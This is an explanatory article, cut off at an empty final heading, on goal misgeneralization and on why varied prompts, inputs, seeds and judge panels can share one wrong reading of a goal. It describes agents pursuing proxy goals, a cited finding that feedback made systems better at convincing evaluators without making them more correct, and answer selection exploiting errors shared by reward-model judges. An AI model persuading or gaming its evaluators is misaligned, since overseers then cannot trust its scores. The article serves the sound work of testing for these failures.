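# Shared misreadings of a goal that survive changes of prompt, input and random seed

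## How tests can agree on the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained model competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those of its training. The failure is hard to notice beforehand because, in training, the wrong goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the goal the designers intended. Testers therefore reword the model's instructions, alter its inputs, or train it again from a different random start, and they count steady behaviour in the model's favour. But all the variants may have picked up the same wrong goal. If so, there is a shared misreading, which means that several supposedly separate tests or models agree on one wrong reading because of a common cause. A reading is the goal or rule that a model has taken from its training or instructions, as shown by its behaviour.

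### The agent that ran past the coin

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent acting in some environment, the score is a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

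In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only reward. The 100,000 generated training levels had varying layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent could still get past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

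"Move right" is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and got the same result. They also made the coin invisible, and the agent's score barely changed. The agent apparently collected coins only by bumping into them on its way right.

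An agent that was merely bad at the game would also have missed coins, so the definition has to exclude incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two probabilities of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through the test environment. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many candidate goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if the agent is following a rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

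They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that followed one memorized route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it works better as a definition than as a test.

Shah and colleagues add the further condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well there. Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, and that learned in training to follow an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres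 in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. A tester who mistakes this kind of failure for incompetence may apply the wrong fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a model which plans with a biased idea of what is valuable can get worse as its understanding of the world improves, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

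Goal misgeneralization is also different from a badly written reward. The CoinRun agent was trained on a correct reward, which it earned if and only if it took the coin, but it scores poorly on that reward. When the reward is at fault, the model scores well on it while doing something nobody wanted. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

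With language models, it can be hard to tell whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour or the model learned the wrong goal from sound training. Developers first pretrain a model on a large corpus, then fine-tune it for a purpose with a smaller round of training. In fine-tuning they often use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned "be informative" from mostly innocent questions. But the people who supplied the preferences were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have favoured exactly that answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can also occur in one system.

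### Why the training data do not settle the goal

The CoinRun training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end", so an agent could earn a perfect score under either reading. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

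Shah and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and looks for three weights that reproduce her choices: $c$ for cost, $s$ for the number of stops and $n$ for flying at night. It sees two choices. Both times Alice takes a night flight, although a cheaper flight is on offer, because hers is the only one without a stop. Her choices then require only that

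$$3c \geq s, \qquad n \geq c + s, \qquad c + n \geq s.$$

Alice's real preferences are $(c, s, n) = (-1, -5, -3)$, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. These weights satisfy the conditions, but so do $(1, -5, 2)$, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant with the second set of weights fits everything it has seen, and more examples of the same kind would not correct it. In the test, it books the flight Alice would like least.

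More careful labelling would not help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained only on correct labels from a human engineer. The model may learn to predict the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they predict different labels when an input fools the engineer.

When several readings of a goal fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, according to Shah and colleagues. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one such reading over another. Developers control the chance part with a random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A new seed changes these elements but not the inductive bias.

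Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rest on simpler features or give more frequent signs of success. Changing the training data can counteract this bias. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduces the fault, but few developers know in advance which feature of their data they need to vary.

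### What the usual checks can catch

Three checks are common. A tester can reword the prompt, if the model takes one, or change the inputs, for example by generating new game levels or altering incidental details of a task. A developer can also repeat the training with a different random seed.

All three tests rest on the same inference. If the model's reading comes from an accident, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, a quirk of one input or an unlucky set of starting weights, then some variant ought to break it. If none does, the reading is probably not an accident. So far the reasoning is good, and such accidents are common enough to be worth looking for. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing little more than the seed. Models with matching scores on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests, which probe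 behaviour that the ordinary data don't determine.

A reading of a goal that is no accident can still differ from the intended one, as CoinRun shows. New levels with the coin still at the right-hand end are a surface variation, a change to a test that leaves the intended goal and the proxy goal predicting the same behaviour. An agent can pass a million of these levels by running right, without having learned anything about coins. A level with the coin halfway along is a separating input, on which the intended goal and a named proxy goal predict different behaviour. One such level gives a tester more evidence about which goal the agent has learned than a million surface variations.

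Changing the random seed doesn't reliably expose the wrong goal either. Langosco and colleagues found the wrong behaviour consistently across several seeds, and the replication by Shah and colleagues averaged over ten. This is a difficulty for the method of D'Amour and colleagues, who look for underspecification in the differences between seeds. CoinRun is underspecified in their sense because the data permit both readings of the goal, but a strong enough inductive bias can lead every seed to the same reading. So although differences between seeds reveal underspecification, agreement between them doesn't rule it out.

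Rewording can fail in much the same way. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for cues that language models unintentionally learn from the batches of data in their later training. When they asked Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something in the form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradiction. Murray and colleagues then rewrote prompts that had produced failures of this general type, 20 times each. The failure rate dropped only marginally, presumably because the rewritten prompts still contained the cue.

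### Individual and common-mode error

In hardware, engineers call this problem common-mode failure. They triplicate parts of an aircraft's control system so that two working units can outvote a faulty one, which is very reliable as long as the units fail independently. If a single cause can disable all three, the extra units add much less protection.

Errors of judgement divide in the same way. Individual error is the part of an error peculiar to one member of a group, and averaging reduces it. Common-mode error is the part that all members have in common, and averaging cannot remove it. The distinction has an exact form for an ensemble, that is, several models whose outputs someone compares or combines. If $M$ models each estimate a number whose true value is $t$, and $\bar f$ is the average of their estimates, then the expected squared error is

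$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - t)^2] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\overline{\text{covar}}.$$

*DICE* (2021) gives the formula and traces it to Ueda and Nakano (1996). The bias is how far off the models are on average. The variance is how much each model scatters around its own typical answer, and the covariance is how much the models scatter in the same direction at the same time.

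With a bias of zero, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, one model has an expected squared error of 1, ten models together have 0.64 and a hundred have 0.604. Adding more models never brings the error below 0.6, and any bias is added in full, however large $M$ is. The formula applies to the CoinRun agents only by analogy, because a goal is not a number, but a preference for "move right" that agents acquire under every seed behaves like the bias term in that training more agents does not reduce it.

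The same thing happens when models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a legal test on which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but identifying that answer took the answer key as well as the votes. The answer key is an external anchor, a source of truth about the intended behaviour that does not come from the models or judges being compared. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use the term nominal redundancy for an extra vote from a model with the same weaknesses, which raises the count without adding protection against error.

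### Where the common part comes from

One source of these shared misreadings is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour rules that are simple for them to represent and learn. This bias comes from the network's design and training method, which stay the same when the seed changes. If the proxy goal is simpler than the intended one, retraining is likely to find it repeatedly.

Shared pretraining can also make tests agree on the wrong goal. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model all inherit what that model learned from its corpus, and separately pretrained models may have learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even on questions that both got wrong. The agreement was stronger between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. A tester who cross-checks results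 using only the best available models may therefore be choosing models that make the same mistakes.

The last source is the testers' own assumptions. A tester who thinks CoinRun is about finishing levels might generate thousands of new levels, count how often the agent reaches the end, and report excellent results, because the tester has misread the goal in the same way as the agent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a close equivalent in software, in which an AI agent misunderstands a specification and then writes both a program and its tests. The program and the tests agree with each other, but both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not absorb the misunderstanding from the first one's code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents that run on the same underlying model share training data and inductive biases, so their mistakes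 may still be somewhat correlated.

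## How much evidence agreement provides

### Odds and likelihood ratios

How much a tester learns from a passed test depends on how probable the pass was under each reading of the goal. Bayes' theorem gives the rule. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that the model has learned the intended goal, $W$ the hypothesis that it has learned one particular proxy goal, and $D$ the result of the test. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(W \mid D)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(D \mid I)}{P(D \mid W)}.$$

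The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one reading divided by its probability under the other. If the result was equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a tester of the CoinRun agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that the agent's goal is "get the coin" and 0.3 that it is "move right". The agent then passes twenty new levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent with either goal would pass each level with the same probability, say 0.99, so the likelihood ratio for the twenty passes is $(0.99/0.99)^{20} = 1$. The probability that the agent has learned the intended goal is still 0.7.

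In the next level the tester puts the coin off the direct route. An agent that pursues coins takes it with probability 0.95, allowing for a clumsy jump, and an agent that runs right takes it by accident with probability 0.05. If the agent takes the coin, the odds become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 44.3,$$

which is a probability of about 0.98. If the agent runs past, the probability falls to about 0.11.

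The result depends on the 0.05 chance that an agent running right touches the coin, which depends on the coin's exact position. If the coin is close enough to the route to make that chance even, the likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.82.

In practice, a surface variation may slightly favour one reading. If the agent would pass each of the twenty levels with probability 0.99 under the intended goal and 0.98 under the proxy, twenty passes would raise the probability of the intended goal from 0.7 to 0.74. Matching the one separating input would take about 290 passes, and even then only if the passes are independent given the agent's goal.

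The twenty passes are evidence against incompetence. An agent that passes a level half the time would pass twenty in a row about once in a million attempts, so surface variations are a reasonable test of whether a model can do a task at all. But testers who disagreed beforehand about which of the two goals the agent is pursuing will disagree just as much afterwards.

### Which tests count as different

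Scientists often repeat a result by different means in order to trust it more, which philosophers of science call robustness analysis. The difficulty is saying how the means have to differ. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, takes his main example from the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that pollen, but the pollen of other plants moved too. This left the possibility that some vital force in living matter might be the cause, so Brown tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin cited the whole series as evidence that the motion came from inside the fluid, as Einstein's molecular explanation of 1905 implied.

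Most of these experiments were very similar to one another. According to Schupbach, each was worth adding because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. By his criterion, a new test adds diversity if the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain a positive result and some surviving rival would strongly explain a negative one. For example, one would expect minerals to move if the fluid causes the motion, but to lie still if a vital force does.

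By this criterion, the twenty CoinRun levels count as one test, however different they look, because none of them rules out "move right" as the goal. The level with the coin off the route is a second test. Whether another level adds evidence depends on which alternative goals remain after those two tests.

Schupbach also analyses how much a successful test supports the favoured hypothesis. He divides the possibilities into that hypothesis, the rival under test, and a catch-all for every other explanation. Eliminating the rival frees its share of the probability, so the favoured hypothesis gains more if the rival was plausible and had fitted the earlier evidence well. However, the catch-all may take some of that share. Suppose the tester had started with 0.5 for "get the coin", 0.3 for "move right" and 0.2 for "pick up any small harmless object", a goal that also leads the agent to the coin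 with probability 0.95. After the same separating input, "move right" falls to 0.02, but "get the coin" rises only to 0.70, because the third reading rises to 0.28. The first example reached 0.98 only because it had just two candidates, so a tester who hasn't thought of the third reading will report far more confidence than the test supports.

The usual alternative to this criterion requires the tests to be statistically independent. In the simplest of several versions, the result of one test must not change the probability of the other's result. Schupbach objects that even good experiments fail this condition. For example, seeing the motion in water makes seeing it in ethanol more likely, since the two set-ups share nearly everything else.

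William Wimsatt's version requires only that the tests be misleading independently of one another. When they are, and each of $n$ tests misleads with probability $p_0$, they all mislead together with probability $p_0^n$. The twenty CoinRun levels don't meet this condition, because if the agent has learned to run right, all twenty are misleading at once. With $p_0 = 0.3$, the probability that they all mislead is therefore 0.3, whereas Wimsatt's formula would give $0.3^{20}$, or about 3 in 100 billion. Schupbach points out that the condition often fails in respectable science too. Experiments with pollen and with minerals could both mislead because of the same liquid or the same way of suspending the particles.

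A third version, from Elisabeth Lloyd, requires each result to support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not the other result is known. Brown's pollens fail this requirement because each further pollen supports the hypothesis less than the one before. The twenty CoinRun levels satisfy it because each gives no support to the intended goal over "move right", whatever happened on the others. So tests can be independent in this sense and still not help distinguish the two goals.

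Independence matters once the tests can separate the readings. Two levels with the coin off the route have a combined likelihood ratio of $19 \times 19 = 361$ if an agent that runs right could hit both coins only by separate accidents. If the second level is almost a copy of the first, the same accident would produce both passes, and the second pass would add very little evidence. A tester should therefore check that a test could expose a surviving rival reading before considering how independent it is of the other tests.

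Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the criterion for experiments such as Perrin's but argues that it fails in many cases where scientific models agree. If several epidemic models all predict that a measure will end an outbreak, the fact that the measure works cannot by itself explain their predictions. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for telling whether the measure works, just as a reading on a scale depends on both the person's weight and the scale being accurate. Harris concludes that the account does not apply where the models make incompatible assumptions about the world and the hypothesis is simply that their common result is true.

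Testing an agent's goal by its behaviour is more like Perrin's case, since a goal would cause the behaviour the tester sees. A panel of AI models that all approve of an answer is closer to the epidemic models. The quality of the answer explains their approval only if they can recognize quality, and they may all fail to do so for the same reason.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose that $J$ judges each score the same answer, where a judge may be a person, a reward model or a language model that someone has instructed to grade. Write the error of judge $j$ as

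$$e_j = c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is the common-mode error and $u_j$ is the individual error of that judge. Both vary from answer to answer and average zero. A liking for long answers, for example, would belong to $c$ if every judge had it. The error of the judges' mean score is then

$$\bar e = c + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} u_j.$$

If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add. Dividing a quantity by $J$ divides its variance by $J^2$, and there are $J$ individual errors, so

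$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

This is the earlier formula for an ensemble with a bias of zero, since the covariance between two judges' errors is $\text{Var}(c)$. Let $r$ be the shared fraction of a single judge's error variance, $\text{Var}(c)/(\text{Var}(c)+\text{Var}(u))$, which is also the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges, each as accurate as these, whose mean would be just as good. It comes from dividing one judge's error variance by that of the mean:

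$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}.$$

As $J$ grows, this number approaches $1/r$ and never passes it.

| Error correlation $r$ | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling $1/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for a decision maker who consults several experts, and remarked on how low they tend to be. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. With $r = 0.6$, thirteen forecasters provide about as much evidence as 1.6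 independent ones, and adding any number of forecasters with the same correlation would not bring that figure to 1.7.

That figure is rough because 0.60 is the correlation between the forecasts, and forecasters who are all partly right will also agree with one another. Calculating the correlation between their errors requires the true answers. Likewise, high agreement between AI judges could mean that they are all accurate or that they share an error, and the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't help until someone has found out which.

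### Why separately built programs fail together

Many tests give only a pass or a fail, with no score to average. The theory for these tests comes from safety-critical software, where engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that such versions will normally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

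Their argument needs only one assumption, that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, defined as the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the derivation in a few lines. Pick two programs independently. On a given input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and since the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. For an input picked at random, one averages this over all inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

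$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is the excess over that probability, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stress that rare failures do not indicate independence, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. If difficulty is 0.4 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, both programs fail 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence.

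Random seeds can take the place of the programming teams. Suppose that 5% of levels have the coin away from the right-hand end, that 90% of seeds produce an agent that misses the coin on those levels, and that no agent fails anywhere else. A single agent then fails on 4.5% of levels. If failures were independent, two agents would fail together on about 0.2% of levels, but they do so on 4.05%, twenty times as often. Once one agent has failed on a level, the chance that another fails on it too is 90%. The failures are correlated even though the seeds were chosen independently, because the same levels are hard for all the agents.

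Voting is less useful than it looks when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. No single input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and about 99% of inputs caused no failures. A majority vote would need five programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but in this population it needs seventeen.

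Majority voting favours the wrong answer when more than half the population fails on an input. In the CoinRun example, a majority vote of three agents fails on 4.86% of all levels, slightly more often than one agent alone, and with more agents the rate approaches the full 5%. The same applies to any misreading that most seeds produce, so retraining more times and going with the majority would make the proxy goal more likely to win the vote.

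Experiments with real programmers support the theory. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that a test of 27 programs written to one missile-launch specification rejected, with high confidence, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and that the programmers tended to make similar mistakes. There was some dispute at the time over whether students fairly represented professional developers.

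In other experiments, incomplete or ambiguous specifications were the main cause of faults shared by several versions of a program. One of them produced three versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Of the 104 faults found, 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing had removed most of the ordinary coding faults, 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. Mistakes about what the program was supposed to do therefore made up a much larger share of the faults after testing.

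Different development methods can make different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller later showed that if the cases that are hard under one method are easy under another, programs developed by the two methods can fail together less often than if they failed independently. Changing the random seed doesn't change the method, so the original result still applies in full.

### What the judges' scores leave open

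All these calculations require the size of the shared error, which testers usually don't know. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it can't be estimated from the judges' scores alone, however many there are.

The proof is short. Leaving aside constant offsets, the score that judge $j$ gives to answer $a$ is

$$s_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality. Now take any function $h$ of the answer that averages zero, and replace $q$ by $q + h$ and $c$ by $c - h$. The two changes cancel, so every score of every judge is the same as before, although both the true quality and the shared error are different.

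For example, suppose a panel of judges gives a long answer 7 points and a short one 5, with hardly any disagreement. The long answer may be better by two points. The two may also be equally good, both worth 6, with every judge overrating the long answer by a point and underrating the short one by a point. Or the short answer may be better by two points, with the judges' bias toward length twice as strong. All three cases produce the same scores, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, as it was for the twenty CoinRun levels. Adding another judge with the same bias won't change that ratio.

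The spread of the scores is no guide either. For a panel of this kind, the expected disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u),$$

which does not contain $c$ at all. A panel can agree closely because its members share a large error, or disagree loudly while its average is excellent. Afrin and Shihab therefore warn against filters that discard the cases on which judges disagree, since these may throw out merely difficult cases and keep the ones on which every judge is confidently wrong.

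The proof leaves room for methods that make assumptions about how the shared error arises. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2026), treats scores as the result of hidden quality and hidden shared influences, and it can recover the quality if its assumptions about their structure are true. But a tester needs evidence beyond the scores to justify those assumptions.

### How searching for high scores enlarges the error

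A shared error does more harm when someone uses the scores to choose between answers. In best-of-$K$ selection, a common method, a model writes $K$ candidate answers and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judges overrate it. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to have an unusually large error in its favour, and the system tends to select it. The judges' individual errors largely cancel in the mean, so the overrating of the selected answer comes mostly from the error they share.

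Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen answer is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v \log K},$$

apart from any constant error that affects all answers to the same prompt equally and so can't change which one wins. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is simply $\text{Var}(\bar e)$, and the logarithm is the natural one. Take a hundred judges, each with an error variance of 1, and a thousand candidates. If the errors are independent, $v$ is 0.01 and the limit is about 0.37 points. With a correlation of 0.6, $v$ is 0.604 and the limit is about 2.9 points. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the thousand candidates, is at most twice these amounts.

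The real damage can be smaller than these upper limits, which apply only to selection from a finite set of candidates. When developers train a model against its judges, the model can keep moving towards answers where the judges are unreliable, and the assumptions behind the limits may then fail.

Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then used reward models to choose among them. On the 120 test problems, a panel of five reward models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for single reward models. More than a third of the problems had at least one correct answer available, so the panel still missed most of the problems it could have got right. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five scores was detectably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers. The language model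 solved only 3% of items, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models.

### Two external anchors

Since the judges' scores are not enough, the tester needs an external anchor. Anchors also have errors: human graders make mistakes, and an automatic checker may reject a right answer because of its format. Let the anchor's value be $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error. Subtracting the anchor from the panel's mean score gives $\bar e - \eta$. If $\eta$ is independent of the judges' errors, the variance of this difference is $\text{Var}(\bar e) + \text{Var}(\eta)$. The anchor's noise enters every judge's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like an error that the judges share.

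Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured the errors against a single held-out reward model, so some of the error that the four models appeared to share may have come from that model instead.

Their remedy is to use two anchors, with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The tester measures the panel's error against each of them and takes the covariance of the two measurements, which is

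$$\text{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\ \bar e - \eta_2) = \text{Var}(\bar e) - \text{Cov}(\bar e, \eta_1) - \text{Cov}(\bar e, \eta_2) + \text{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2).$$

If the two anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the variance the tester wants to estimate remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as Afrin and Shihab added noise to the anchor, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

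The simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, but real anchors may not. If the two anchors share an error with each other but not with the judges, the last term of the formula is positive and the panel looks worse than it is. An anchor that shares the judges' error is more dangerous. If both anchors are biased toward long answers exactly as much as the judges are, the bias cancels out of both measurements and the tester finds no common-mode error. Adding more anchors with the same bias would not change this result.

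For that reason, Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the final answer together with a held-out judge. Two language models don't qualify just because they have different names. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models therefore tended to contradict each other on the open-ended prompts, where the answers couldn't be checked exactly.

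Using good anchors also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab extended their method to give an upper limit on the panel's error that holds with a chosen probability, and applied it to the mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, method and number of candidates, the resulting limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

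## Changing the inputs so that rival goals come apart

Separating inputs rarely turn up by chance. A tester who makes new levels with the generator that made the training levels gets the same coincidences back, so the tester has to find the coincidences and break them on purpose. The procedure goes as follows:

1. List everything that stayed constant in training and everything that rose and fell with success.
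2. Turn each item into a candidate proxy goal, and drop any candidate that would have scored badly in training.
3. For each proposed input, write down what a model with each goal would do.
4. Keep the inputs on which these predictions differ, and add control inputs that show whether the model is still competent.

### What training held constant

The hardest constants to list are those nobody thinks of as features of the task. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a grid world earns a reward for each apple and a penalty for each collision with a monster. Shields earn no reward, but each protects the agent from one monster. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so "collect shields" fitted the training nearly as well as "collect shields while there are monsters". In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all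 the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this fault. To predict it, a tester would have had to notice that short episodes almost always contain monsters.

The examples in a prompt can also share a feature that makes two goals hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, in which the model first asks the user for the unknown values. All ten had exactly two unknowns, so a possible proxy goal is "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but these also require a question under the intended goal. An expression with no unknowns requires none, yet when given "6 + 2", Gopher asked what 6 was.

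Other proxies come from things that varied in training, but together with success. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they instead gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

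The list should also include features rewarded in earlier stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. The retrained agents kept some preference for the first object's features, even those that the second stage never rewarded.

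### A table for the CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a game built to measure generalization. Its generator can produce as many different levels as needed, but it always places the coin at the far right.

For the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the list of constants might begin with these: the coin was at the right-hand end, it was next to a wall, and it was the only thing to collect. These give the proxy goals "move right", "go to the end wall" and "pick up any small harmless object". Successful agents also stayed alive, but the second step rules out survival as a candidate, because an agent that cared only about survival could have stood still at the start and earned nothing.

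| Input | Get the coin | Move right | Go to the end wall | Pick up any small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout, coin at the right-hand end | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| New background, coin at the right-hand end | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Noise in the image, coin at the right-hand end | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
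| Coin halfway along, off the direct route | Takes the coin | Runs past it | Runs past it | Takes the coin |
| No coin, end wall that the agent can pass through | No clear prediction | Passes through the wall | Stops at the wall | No clear prediction |
| Coin at the right-hand end, harmless gem off the route | Ignores the gem | Ignores the gem | Ignores the gem | Goes for the gem |

The first three inputs are surface variations, because all four goals lead to the same behaviour on them. Noise may make the agent clumsier, but it does so whichever goal the agent has. Using more layouts doesn't help either. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels and Shah and colleagues on about 100 million, and in both cases the agents ran past the coin.

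No single row separates all four goals, but each goal has a different pattern across the last three rows. For instance, "move right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behavior when the coin is moved, so a tester who stopped there would know that the agent had the wrong goal but not which one.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished "move right" from "go to the end wall" by giving the agent an end wall it could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, as expected if its goal was "move right". Their training method also uses a critic, which estimates future reward while the rest of the network chooses the actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have picked "go to the end wall",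 which the agent's behaviour contradicts.

A table like this can become very large. Brown and Young used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They used three quarters of the data to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. When a model's preferences are this orderly, a tester can fill in much of the table without running every row. However, each of these agents came from a single training run on a simple maze task.

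### Controls and baselines

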